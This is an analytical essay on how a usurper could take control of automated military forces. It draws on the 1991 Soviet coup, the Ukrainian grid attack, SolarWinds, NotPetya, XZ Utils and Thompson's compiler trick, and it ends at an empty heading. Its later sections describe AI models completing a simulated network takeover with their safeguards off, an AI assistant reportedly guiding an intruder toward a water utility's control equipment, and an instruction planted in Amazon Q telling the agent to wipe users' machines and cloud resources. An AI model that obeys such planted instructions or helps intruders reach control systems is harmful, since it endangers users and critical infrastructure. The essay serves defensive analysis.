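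Adding checks stops more false orders but also blocks more genuine ones. Suppose an order must pass *m* independent checks, each of which passes a genuine order in wartime with probability *r* and a false one with probability *q*. A genuine order then succeeds with probability *r*<sup>*m*</sup> and a false one with probability *q*<sup>*m*</sup>. With invented values of *r* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.1, one check passes 95% of genuine orders and 10% of false ones, while three checks pass about 86% of genuine orders and 0.1% of false ones.

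It matters a great deal that the checks are independent. If one security service guards all three, a plotter who wins over that service gets past all of them. The extra two checks then add almost no protection against that plotter, but they still block some genuine orders.

A nuclear state may fear that one blocked order will make it miss its only chance to retaliate. An automated army usually loses much less if a failed check leaves a patrol of ground robots idle for three hours, particularly in peacetime and in the capital. It could therefore use strict locks on machines stationed near parliament and looser ones at the front, provided that nobody could quietly move the loosely locked machines to the capital.

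### The Soviet briefcases in August 1991

The Soviet counterpart of the football was the Cheget, a terminal in a briefcase from which its holder could authorise a nuclear strike. President Mikhail Gorbachev, Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov and Chief of the General Staff Mikhail Moiseyev each had one. Yazov and the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, led the coup that began on 18 August 1991, two days before Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty decentralising the union, as the National Security Archive recounts. Moiseyev's role is less clear. The Los Angeles Times (1991) first named him as a supporter, then printed a correction because nobody had established that he backed the coup.

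Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. In *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, Tsypkin (2004) translates evidence that Russian prosecutors collected from the officers who looked after his nuclear terminal. The three officers on duty were in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from Gorbachev's. At 4.32 pm they lost every line except a radio telephone to a local exchange, where operators blamed a breakdown. A few minutes later General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the head officer that the equipment should stay off for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew about it. The officers took orders only from Gorbachev, but their direct line to him was also dead.

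The commander of the whole group, Colonel Vasil'ev, was staying at a nearby military resort without a radio, television or telephone. When he arrived the next morning to change the watch, a KGB border guard turned him away and gave him a transistor radio, on which he learned of the coup.

In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev ran the General Staff division responsible for the president's terminal. He heard about the fault after 5 pm, asked someone to look into it and went home as usual, according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*. At 7.45 the next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide had cut the cable. Boldyrev had already heard the plotters' announcement on the radio, and he drew his own conclusions. His superior ordered him to bring the terminal back to Moscow, but he could not telephone his officers in Foros until a deputy head of the KGB gave permission. The officers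 left that afternoon and flew to Moscow in the president's plane with the terminal, whose memory was now blank.

The plotters had disabled Gorbachev's credential without learning any codes, but they did not gain the use of it. After his terminal disappeared from the network, operators in Moscow deactivated the other two. Moiseyev later told an Italian newspaper that he had made all three briefcases useless by changing the codes. The commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force doubted that the coup would last, and Tsypkin, citing what he calls well-informed sources, reports that they agreed to block nuclear orders from the plotters. Vice-President Gennady Yanaev, the coup's figurehead, could have claimed a backup briefcase as Gorbachev's legal successor, but there is no evidence that anyone gave him one. The officers who could have activated it had good reason to wait and see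 who won, as officers do in other coups.

Witnesses disagree about whether the Soviet Union could have fired its missiles during those days. Boldyrev testified that the whole command system stopped working without the president's terminal. Yuri Maslyukov, who oversaw the defence industry, said that the General Staff could retaliate without the president. According to the newspaper, the briefcases sent *authorising* codes, while other officers held the *enabling* codes that let missiles fire. An unnamed Western analyst told it that most of the systems could be enabled without authorisation. If so, Gorbachev's briefcase represented his right to decide but gave him little physical control. Time reported a year later that Boris Yeltsin's set worked only together with the defence minister's. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because of secrecy. When Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about it on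 2 September 1991, the answers did not reassure him, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

The coup failed for reasons that had little to do with missiles, which could not be used to clear the crowd around the parliament. The plotters sent soldiers and elite KGB units into Moscow, but the troops refused to fire on the demonstrators or disperse them, according to *The August Coup* (17 Moments in Soviet History). By 21 August the leaders had given up. Gorbachev ordered Moiseyev to return the units that had backed the coup to their bases and to obey only the president in future, according to another report in the Los Angeles Times (1991).

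As defence minister, Yazov could give those troops orders without stealing any credentials. If he had commanded automated brigades that accepted his credential, the refusals that ended the coup might not have happened. Gorbachev could not have revoked the credential because his communication lines had been cut. Tsypkin thinks the technical barriers to a faction seizing the missiles were sound, but that the system was weak because the KGB controlled the president's telephones and officers were too used to fearing the KGB to object. Yeltsin later broke up the KGB, and the Kremlin has since kept the president's communications and bodyguards outside the KGB's main successor.

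### Loading and replacing keys on uncrewed weapons

Anyone who gets hold of a rifle or a tank can use it, but an uncrewed vehicle needs a radio link, and a well-protected link needs a key. These machines can therefore have something like the locks that armies once reserved for nuclear weapons. Many lack them because cheap drones built from commercial parts often have weak encryption or none.

On a protected link, the control station and the vehicle usually share a secret key, *k*. Encryption with this key hides the orders going out and the video coming back. Encryption alone does not prove who sent an order, so the station also attaches a short tag to each order *m*, computed as *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), where MAC stands for message authentication code. The vehicle repeats the calculation and ignores the order if its result differs from *t*. An attacker without the key can still jam the link.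 Checking the tag is faster than checking a digital signature, but anyone who captures one vehicle can obtain the key to all the others that use it.

A technician can load keys into a vehicle from a handheld device before a mission, or the station can send them by radio, encrypted under a separate key that the vehicle stores. Each key has a fixed lifetime, perhaps a day or a week. If thieves copy a weekly key at a random moment and nobody notices, they can use it for three and a half days on average, compared with twelve hours for a daily key. But any vehicle that misses a key change is cut off, so frequent changes create a smaller version of Feaver's dilemma. Operators can also order a vehicle to erase its keys, and some hardware erases them when somebody opens the case.

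Revoking a key is awkward when many machines share it, because the army has to give a new key to all of them except the captured one. With 1,024 vehicles, contacting each survivor separately takes 1,023 messages. Cryptographers reduce this number by arranging the vehicles like players in a knockout tournament. Each vehicle has its own key, shares another with its first-round opponent, another with the group of four around them, and so on up to the key for the whole fleet. A captured vehicle therefore holds ten shared keys. The army replaces each of them, sending one message to each half of the group that shares the key, except in the captured vehicle's pair, where only one vehicle remains. This takes 2 × 10 − 1 = 19 messages. A usurper who controls the computer that distributes keys could cut a loyal control station out of the fleet with equally few messages.

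Replacing keys regularly works only if the thief cannot get the new ones as well. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold key lists to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. For years, changing the keys did not protect the Navy because Walker or an accomplice supplied the new ones. The Soviets used the keys to read messages rather than to send false orders, which would have deceived the Navy once and probably exposed Walker.

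### What a stolen credential gives its holder

Someone with a stolen credential can give orders in the owner's name and can often read what the machines report. A thief who wants power and not just information may need more than the credential.

People who stole a command credential would still need to know where the machines are, what each can do and how to word a task. This requirement protects nuclear weapons well, because the format of orders is secret and few people have practised using it. It may protect an automated brigade poorly, because armies want control software that a tired operator can learn in a week. A stolen login may therefore open a map of every vehicle and a list of tasks to choose from.

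Logistics are harder to take over with a stolen credential, because the people who charge, rearm and repair the robots can still stop work. This safeguard is lost if machines do those jobs too and accept the same credential.

A usurper also has to persuade people outside the force to accept the orders as those of a government. In August 1991 the plotters had ministries, tanks and two of the three nuclear briefcases, while Yeltsin had an elected office and growing recognition abroad. Senior officers noticed that support was moving towards Yeltsin. Machines would not respond to such a shift, so a lack of acceptance would do less to stop an automated coup in its first hours. Acceptance would still matter to tax collectors, bankers and provincial governors, whose cooperation a usurper needs for much longer.

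### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Digital signatures protect a root authority only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them means changing the algorithms themselves. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. The findings do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they have brought their own switch to those standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

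They had told the US government first. On 2 December the NSA, the signals intelligence agency, and two other federal bodies said jointly that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards, and to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agency wants these networks to be able to swap one algorithm for another, ahead of a deadline on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

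Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. Whitehouse did not expect that criminals could exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security". The centre has kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

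People outside government differed over how worried to be. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects this and other reactions. Experts cited in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they spoke before the companies released their statement. In it, the companies confirmed weaknesses but did not say how much work an attack would take, or whether an attacker could forge signatures or only read traffic.

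The difference is crucial for command credentials. If an attack could forge the signatures that an army's machines check, an enemy could calculate the root's private key from the public key in any captured robot. No missing card or bribed technician would alert the owner. Whitehouse's reassurance about criminals is of little use here, since foreign states are among the most likely attackers of an army's root key. Links that use only shared keys loaded by hand should be safer if the weakness is confined to public-key methods, as Prince's advice suggests.

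The NSA also warns that adversaries are storing encrypted traffic to read later. A recording of a key being sent to a vehicle is dangerous if the key is still in use when someone decrypts it. Old orders are of little use to a forger because machines reject expired ones.

Changing algorithms across an armed force will be slow. The US nuclear command network alone consists of perhaps 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and the Pentagon is already replacing many of them for other reasons. A robot with its signature check built into a chip may have to go back to a workshop. A machine that can be updated by radio has to use the old root key to verify the new one, so anyone who could forge the old key's signature could install a root key of their own. Loading the new key by hand avoids this, but only if the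 army can trust the technicians.

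## Taking over a control centre with stolen logins

If an intruder can log in at a control centre, the centre's own software will sign and send their orders, so they don't need to forge a signature. There is no public record of anyone taking over an army's robots this way. The best evidence comes from electricity companies, where a few people at screens also direct many distant machines.

### From the operator's screen to the switch

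An industrial control system is a network of computers that people use to run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and electrical switches. In a power distribution company, the operator's workstation shows a map of the local grid, including the circuit breakers at each substation, which are heavy switches that can each cut the current to a whole town.

To open a breaker, the operator clicks on its symbol and confirms the choice. A server looks up the breaker's address and sends a short message across the company's network. At the substation, a converter translates the message into the older format that the equipment there uses and passes it to a controller. The controller closes a relay, which releases a spring inside the breaker that forces the contacts apart. A sensor then reports the new position, and the symbol on the screen changes colour.

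The system usually checks the operator's identity only once, at login. Many of the message formats date from a time when the wires ran only between a company's own buildings, and their designers left out authentication. A controller that uses these formats acts on any well-formed message that reaches it along the expected path. Utilities keep their controllers for decades, so the old formats remain common.

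Signed commands would stop someone who had tapped into the line from injecting false ones, but they would not stop someone who had taken over the workstation. To stop that person, the company has to notice that a stranger is using the account or limit what any one workstation can do.

### Ukraine, 23 December 2015

The first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power cut hit three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. The fullest account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre.

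The attack began with emails to office workers, who opened Word and Excel attachments and enabled the small programs embedded in them, which installed malware. The investigators found no sign that the attackers had exploited a software flaw to get in, and date the campaign from March 2015. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) places the emails in the summer and gives their subject line as "Mobilization".

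Once inside, the attackers recorded keystrokes to collect passwords. They then probably stopped relying on the malware and moved through the network as if they were employees. They also seem to have targeted the directory, the server that controls which accounts exist and what each may do. It is the closest thing an office network has to a root authority.

The companies kept their control systems on a separate network behind a firewall, but some staff could reach it remotely through an encrypted connection. That connection apparently required only a username and password. If it had also required a code from a physical token, a copied password would not have been enough to log in.

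Besides stealing logins, the attackers had to learn how to run a grid with three different control programs, one for each company. They also wrote software to disable the converters at the substations. SANS and E-ISAC have high confidence that the attackers tested their methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

The power began to go out at about 3.30 pm. According to the official US alert, ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the attacks on the three companies started within 30 minutes of one another, and several people operated the breakers remotely. Operators watched as the attackers moved the cursors on their screens and shut down substations. The attackers logged the operators out of their workstations and changed the passwords so they could not log back in.

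About 225,000 customers lost power. The usual count of affected substations is at least 27, which SANS and E-ISAC consider too low. Their summary lists 30 at just one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo.

The attackers then tried to keep the power off. They overwrote the software in the substation converters, so that even a recovered workstation could not order the breakers to close. They wiped workstations and servers and set backup power supplies to switch off during the blackout. Sobczak and Behr report that one control centre lost its backup power at 6 pm. Thousands of calls, which investigators later traced to Russia, also jammed a company's telephone lines.

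The companies recovered by giving up remote control. Their staff disconnected the infected workstations and servers from the grid (Insurance Journal, 2016) and ran the equipment by hand. Most places had electricity again in less than six hours, but the companies stayed in manual mode for months because they did not trust their own networks. The attack took a lot of planning but affected only a very small share of Ukraine's electricity consumers.

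ICS-CERT relied on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations and could not examine the technical evidence independently. The SANS team saw malware samples and some logs, but nobody had recorded the network traffic during the attack. Both say the attackers opened the breakers themselves, using the companies' own control software. SANS and E-ISAC think malware called BlackEnergy captured the passwords the attackers used, but ICS-CERT only suspects this.

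Ukraine's security service blamed Russia almost immediately. SANS and E-ISAC declined to name a culprit. The US government formally attributed the attack to Russian state hackers in a 2021 update to its alert. Sobczak and Behr reported that Russian businessmen held majority stakes in two of the three companies, but that most of the experts they consulted still thought a state had sponsored the attack.

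### Norway and Poland in 2025

Intruders at a Norwegian dam seem to have needed far less preparation. On 7 April 2025 they opened a valve at the Risevatnet dam in Bremanger, and it stayed fully open for about four hours before anyone noticed. Roughly 500 extra litres a second ran into a river that could carry many times as much, and nobody was hurt. The owner suspected that the intruders got in through a weak password on a control panel reachable over the internet. In August Beate Gangås, the head of Norway's Police Security Service, blamed pro-Russian hackers and said such operations aim to spread fear. Russia's embassy in Oslo rejected the accusation.

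The attack in Poland on 29 December 2025 was much larger. It hit about thirty wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported a month later that the attackers had entered the wind and solar farms through internet-facing firewalls that did not require a second proof of identity, and had found equipment that still used its factory passwords. The attackers damaged the controllers' software, and the grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating power. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program that would have wiped the computers, and the heat supply continued.

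Investigators disagree about which Russian agency was behind the Polish attack. CERT Polska linked the attackers' servers to a group associated with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security company ESET attributed the wiping software, with less than full confidence, to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence that many experts also blame for the 2015 blackout.

In wartime, even the effect of a cyberattack may be unclear. Sandworm broke into a Ukrainian energy facility in June 2022 and attacked it that October, when Russian missiles and drones were causing power cuts every day. The Record quotes an investigator who could not tell how much of the outages the hackers had caused. A government facing a coup could have the same difficulty if some of its machines stopped responding during a storm or a jamming attack.

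### The UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network

The attackers in Ukraine were highly skilled and spent more than six months inside the companies' networks. AI models can now do some of this work in hours. The evidence is in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built. It took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, it has no weak path planted for the model to find.

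The models started with a computer on the network and no login for the company's systems. Their only instruction was to obtain the password hash of the administrator for the part of the network that held research. A password hash is a scrambled version of a password, and on Windows networks a thief can often log in with the hash itself. That administrator controls the other accounts in that part of the network, so the goal resembled capturing a root authority.

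OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before its release, and published the results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. (Twelve successes in twelve tries do not prove that the model always succeeds. One with a true success rate of 78% would manage such a streak about one time in twenty.)

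*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the test easier. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Automatic security software was running, but no security team was there to respond to alarms. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security fixes issued from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines meant to stand in the way.

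The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. A military command network may avoid commercial cloud services too, so the second difference matters less here.

The test ended with an administrator's account and involved no physical equipment. The institute has a separate simulation of an industrial control system, called Cooling Tower, which no model could complete in the spring of 2026. A later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

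The institute said the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the cyber abilities of both successful models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Criminals and spies seldom need anything so advanced. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from four companies reached real systems, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the weaknesses involved are all familiar (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In January 2026 an unidentified attacker who broke into a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, made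 extensive use of AI tools. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude pointed the intruder towards the utility's control equipment.

### How far the comparison with armed machines holds

An automated brigade would share the grid's central weakness, because many machines would accept commands from a few workstations. SANS and E-ISAC propose limiting each workstation to one area, so that an intruder using the one for the eastern breakers cannot operate the western ones. An army with 1,000 robots could likewise let each of ten workstations command only 100. But an intruder who had taken control of the directory could give one account the right to command all 1,000.

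The attackers in Ukraine had an easier task than a usurper would. They only had to open the breakers, which took minutes, and could then destroy the communication equipment. A usurper has to keep giving orders for hours or days and must therefore leave the links working, so the lawful commanders could use them to regain control. If the usurper changed the passwords, this would delay the commanders, as it delayed the Ukrainian operators, but not for long if they had a second control centre with its own credentials.

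Learning the system may be easier in an army than it was in Ukraine. The attackers there had to learn three control programs, but an intruder would have to learn only one if the defence ministry bought the same program for every brigade. Buying several programs would make the intruder's work harder, but it would also make it harder for a second control centre to take over from the first.

The biggest difference is in how people get control back. A substation stays at a known address, and a crew can drive there and close its breakers by hand. Most armed robots have no driver's seat, and they move around. A robot under hostile orders may also fire on the people who come to switch it off. Even if every robot stayed put, held its fire and had an off switch on its side, 50 teams that needed 20 minutes for each machine would take nearly seven hours to reach 1,000 of them, which is longer than most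 of the Ukrainian customers were without electricity.

Armies could fit manual controls to their machines, but enemy soldiers at the front could use them. Such controls make more sense on machines stationed in a capital, where misuse of the command network may be a greater threat to the government than an invading army.

Disconnecting the control centre may not help either. The Polish wind farms kept generating after they lost contact with the grid companies, as everyone wanted, but a robot that keeps carrying out its last order could go on blockading a parliament. Designers can make robots stop when they lose contact, though an enemy at the front could then halt them by jamming the radio. Unlike a power company, a government under attack doesn't need its machines to work again that evening. It might be safe if they all stood still, provided that it had enough loyal police and soldiers to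 deal with the plotters.

### Are military networks better defended?

Armed forces keep their most important networks separate from the internet and employ people to monitor them, so an attacker who can break into a regional power company's network might fail to break into a military one.

The Ukrainian companies had also separated their networks, but the attackers used the connection that staff had kept for convenience. A remotely operated robot needs a radio link, so its network cannot be completely closed. Separation also does little against administrators who already work inside the network, or against malicious software that arrives as a properly signed update.

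The best public evidence about weapons comes from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed the Pentagon's tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Testers found serious weaknesses in nearly all the major programmes they examined, often with only simple tools. One pair of testers got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

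One of the tests closely resembled the attack in Ukraine. The testers took over the operators' terminals, saw what the operators saw, and could manipulate the system while watching how the operators reacted. Another team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

Active defence did not always help. In one test the alarm system detected the intruders, but the users ignored it because it always showed red. The Pentagon also did not reliably fix the weaknesses that testers found. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 listed in an earlier assessment.

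Programme officials told the auditors that their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. This objection was fair in some cases, because certain test teams started with access that an outsider would have had to gain. But the testers usually had only days or weeks, while a foreign intelligence service can take years. The auditors concluded that the Pentagon probably knew of only a fraction of its weaknesses. The report does not name the weapons, so readers cannot tell how many resembled armed robots.

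In a 2021 follow-up, the auditors found that the Pentagon had improved its guidance, hired more experts and tested more often. Of the five programmes they examined, three had no cybersecurity requirements in their contracts when the Pentagon awarded them. A supplier has little reason to build in protection that the contract doesn't mention, and adding it later costs more. Both audits are several years old, and neither shows how the ground robots of 2026 would fare.

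US government testers attacked two civilian operators of critical infrastructure and gained control of the central account system at both, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Only one security team detected and contained the initial break-in. An army's security staff may do better than either team, but they will have the same difficulty as the Ukrainian operators if the intruder logs in with a colleague's password and does nothing unusual until the day of the coup.

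## Corrupting the software updates a force trusts

An army that keeps intruders out of its control centres still has to update its robots' software to fix faults and cope with new kinds of jamming. An update can also change how a robot checks its orders, so someone who slips code into one could make every robot accept a different root key and would not need a stolen login. An attack that reaches its targets through software or parts they trust is called a supply-chain compromise. The best-documented cases involve office and server software.

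### What each check on an update proves

Suppose a manufacturer wants to fix a steering fault in a ground robot. A programmer edits the source code, the human-readable text of the program, and saves the change in a shared store. A colleague reviews it. A build server then runs a compiler, which translates the source code into machine code that the robot runs. After testers try the result on a few robots, the manufacturer signs the finished file with its private key and puts it on a download server. The army copies the file to its robots, and each one checks the signature before installing it.

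The store's records show whose account made the change, but not who was using the account. The review shows that a second person saw the source code and did not object. Tests show how the software behaved in the situations the testers thought of. The signature, like one on an order, proves only that somebody used the key on this exact file. A robot that also compares version numbers can reject an old release with a known flaw.

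No step in this sequence checks that the file the manufacturer signed was built from the source code the colleague read. If an attacker alters the software before signing, the manufacturer signs the altered version and every robot accepts it, because the signature proves only that the file came from the manufacturer.

### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors and manages computer networks, including many in the US government. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service entered the company's systems as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors. The intruders studied the company for at least nine months. In October 2019 they tested whether they could add code to Orion.

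CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a program that the attackers put on the build server. When an Orion build began, the program swapped one source file for a version containing a backdoor, and it restored the original once the build had finished. The attackers left the stored source code alone, so a programmer who looked at it the next day would have found nothing wrong. The program also checked that the original file was the version the attackers had planned to replace, because a mismatch could have made the build fail and led developers to investigate.

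SolarWinds then signed the software as usual. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signature on one corrupted file to 24 March 2020. After a customer installed the software, the backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks, then contacted the attackers with messages that looked like Orion's normal traffic.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the corrupted versions. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them this way. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers with no internet connection, so the backdoor could not contact the attackers. The attackers ignored most of the rest. SolarWinds had an interest in a low figure and based it on a sample of internet records, but The Washington Times (2021) gives a similar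 total of nine federal agencies and 100 companies.

FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, discovered the attack. Neither the government nor SolarWinds had found it, although two customers had sent support inquiries that turned out to be related, as SC Media reported. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that the discovery began in late November 2020 with an alert that a second phone, which the employee had not registered, had been added to an employee's account to receive login codes. The first clue therefore came from what the intruders did after they got in, not from the update. More than 100 staff worked on the investigation, and when they had run out of other leads they took the whole Orion program apart. They told SolarWinds on 12 December, almost nine months after the date on the signature.

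FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy then used a feature in the backdoor's code to switch it off. This did not remove intruders already inside, who had often switched to ordinary stolen logins and deleted the backdoor. Six months after the discovery, the government was still clearing them out of its networks, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022). GAO found that some agencies had kept too few records to show what had happened.

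Details were still emerging years later. Gizmodo's *The SolarWinds Hack Was More Humiliating for the Government Than We Thought* describes an internal Treasury investigation that found the hackers may have had access to every Treasury email address from July 2020. They lost access that October when the department, apparently unaware of them, changed its system.

### NotPetya, 2017

The people behind NotPetya used similar access to destroy data. They had broken into the company that makes M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian businesses used, and put a backdoor into three of its updates between April and June 2017. According to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*, on 27 June the attackers used an administrator's stolen login to redirect the company's update server to one of their own, and for about three hours and twenty minutes they sent NotPetya to M.E.Doc's customers. The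 malware encrypted the customers' files and displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had tried to make the data unrecoverable.

ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) explains that the backdoor collected the official registration number of each organisation that used the program, so the attackers knew whose computers they were in and could have been selective. But NotPetya also spread by itself between computers on the same network, and it reached about 200,000 machines worldwide, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018). The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million. A Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals lost its most important clinical systems for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. The indictment blames NotPetya on officers of Sandworm, the unit also accused of the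 2015 blackout.

Outsiders cannot tell how much of this spread the attackers wanted. ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Cisco Talos thinks the intended targets included foreign companies that did business there. A usurper would have more reason than a saboteur to avoid self-spreading code, because it might disable the robots the usurper meant to use.

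The attackers also lost their access to most of Ukraine's businesses, because the attack exposed the backdoor. Cisco Talos doubted that they would have given this up unless they had, or could easily get, something similar elsewhere.

The attackers had already lost their access once by accident. M.E.Doc sent out an update with the backdoor on 15 May and another without it on 17 May. Most customers had installed the second update by 18 May, when the attackers tried to spread an earlier piece of ransomware, and it infected few computers. ESET suspects the attackers had not expected the second update.

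### XZ Utils, 2024

An attacker added a backdoor to XZ Utils, a small set of file-compression programs included in many Linux systems, without having to break in. Volunteers maintained the project. research!rsc's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, compiled by the programmer Russ Cox, follows a contributor called "Jia Tan", who arrived in late 2021 and did useful work for more than two years. The project eventually made Jia Tan a maintainer, with the power to approve changes and publish releases. Jia Tan, whose real identity remains unknown, then added the backdoor, which would have let its owner run commands on other people's servers without logging in.

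Most of the malicious code was in the public source code, disguised as damaged files for testing the program. The script that activated it was only in the release packages that Jia Tan prepared. Someone reviewing the public source code would therefore have seen odd test files but nothing that used them.

Andres Freund, a database developer with no training in security research, discovered the backdoor after noticing that remote logins to a test system were using too much processor time. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3, and traced the delay to XZ. Freund published the findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first corrupted release. Most of the Linux versions that had adopted the release were still in testing, but a few months later it could have been on a large share of the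 world's servers.

Liguori (2024) pointed out on the same mailing list 37 minutes later that the attacker evidently held the project's signing key and could have altered older releases too. So going back to an earlier version was not obviously safe.

Because XZ is open software, Freund could examine the backdoor's code even though he was an outsider. But he would have had much less reason to look if the backdoor had run half a second faster, so the case doesn't show that openness is enough protection. The public also hears only about the plots that somebody discovers, so XZ is poor evidence of how often such plots fail. A weapons manufacturer would at least check the identity of its own programmers, which volunteer projects seldom do, but it may still build its products on components from those projects.

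### Thompson's compiler

Even a perfect review of the source code can miss a backdoor. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attack he described has three steps.

1. Alter the compiler so that, whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password. The login program's source code stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see the alteration.
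2. Alter the compiler again so that, whenever it translates a compiler, it adds both alterations to the result.
3. Translate this altered compiler once, then delete both alterations from its source code. Programmers normally use the existing compiler to produce the next version, so it will put them back every time.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but every login program still accepts the secret password. The same trick would work on the software a robot uses to check orders. The manufacturer could read every line of that software's source code, find no fault, and still ship robots that obey one extra key.

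David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling. Let *S* be the compiler's source code and *A* the suspect compiler, which was supposedly made by using *A* itself to translate *S*. The tester translates *S* with an unrelated compiler, *T*, to get a new compiler, *X*. *X* will not match *A* byte for byte, because *T* translates differently, but it should behave as *S* specifies. The tester then translates *S* again with *X* to get *Y*. If *A* has not been tampered with, *X* and *A* translate *S* the same way, so *Y* and *A* should be identical. A difference means that *A* contains something *S* does not account for. The test can miss the trick if *T* contains it too, and it gives false alarms if the compiler's output depends on details such as the time of day.

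Spies have easier methods than Thompson's. The SolarWinds attackers also produced a corrupt product from clean source code, by swapping a file for a few minutes during each build.

### A planted instruction in an AI coding assistant

In July 2025 an attacker got a plain-English instruction into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers. The instruction was for the AI agent to wipe the user's computer and delete the user's files and other resources in Amazon's cloud. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the attacker had used an access token with too many permissions in the system that builds the software. Amazon published the altered version on 17 July and replaced it about a week later, after outside researchers had warned about it.

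People had installed the assistant nearly a million times in all, though far fewer would have received that particular version. Amazon said the planted code had an error that kept it from running, and that no customer lost anything. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that they wanted to embarrass Amazon over its security.

The attacker did not have to write a program that deletes files, because the assistant could already delete them when told to. An armed robot that takes instructions from a language model would have the same weakness. A few sentences in a configuration file might redirect it, and a scanner that looks for malicious code could miss them.

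### What an update could do for a usurper

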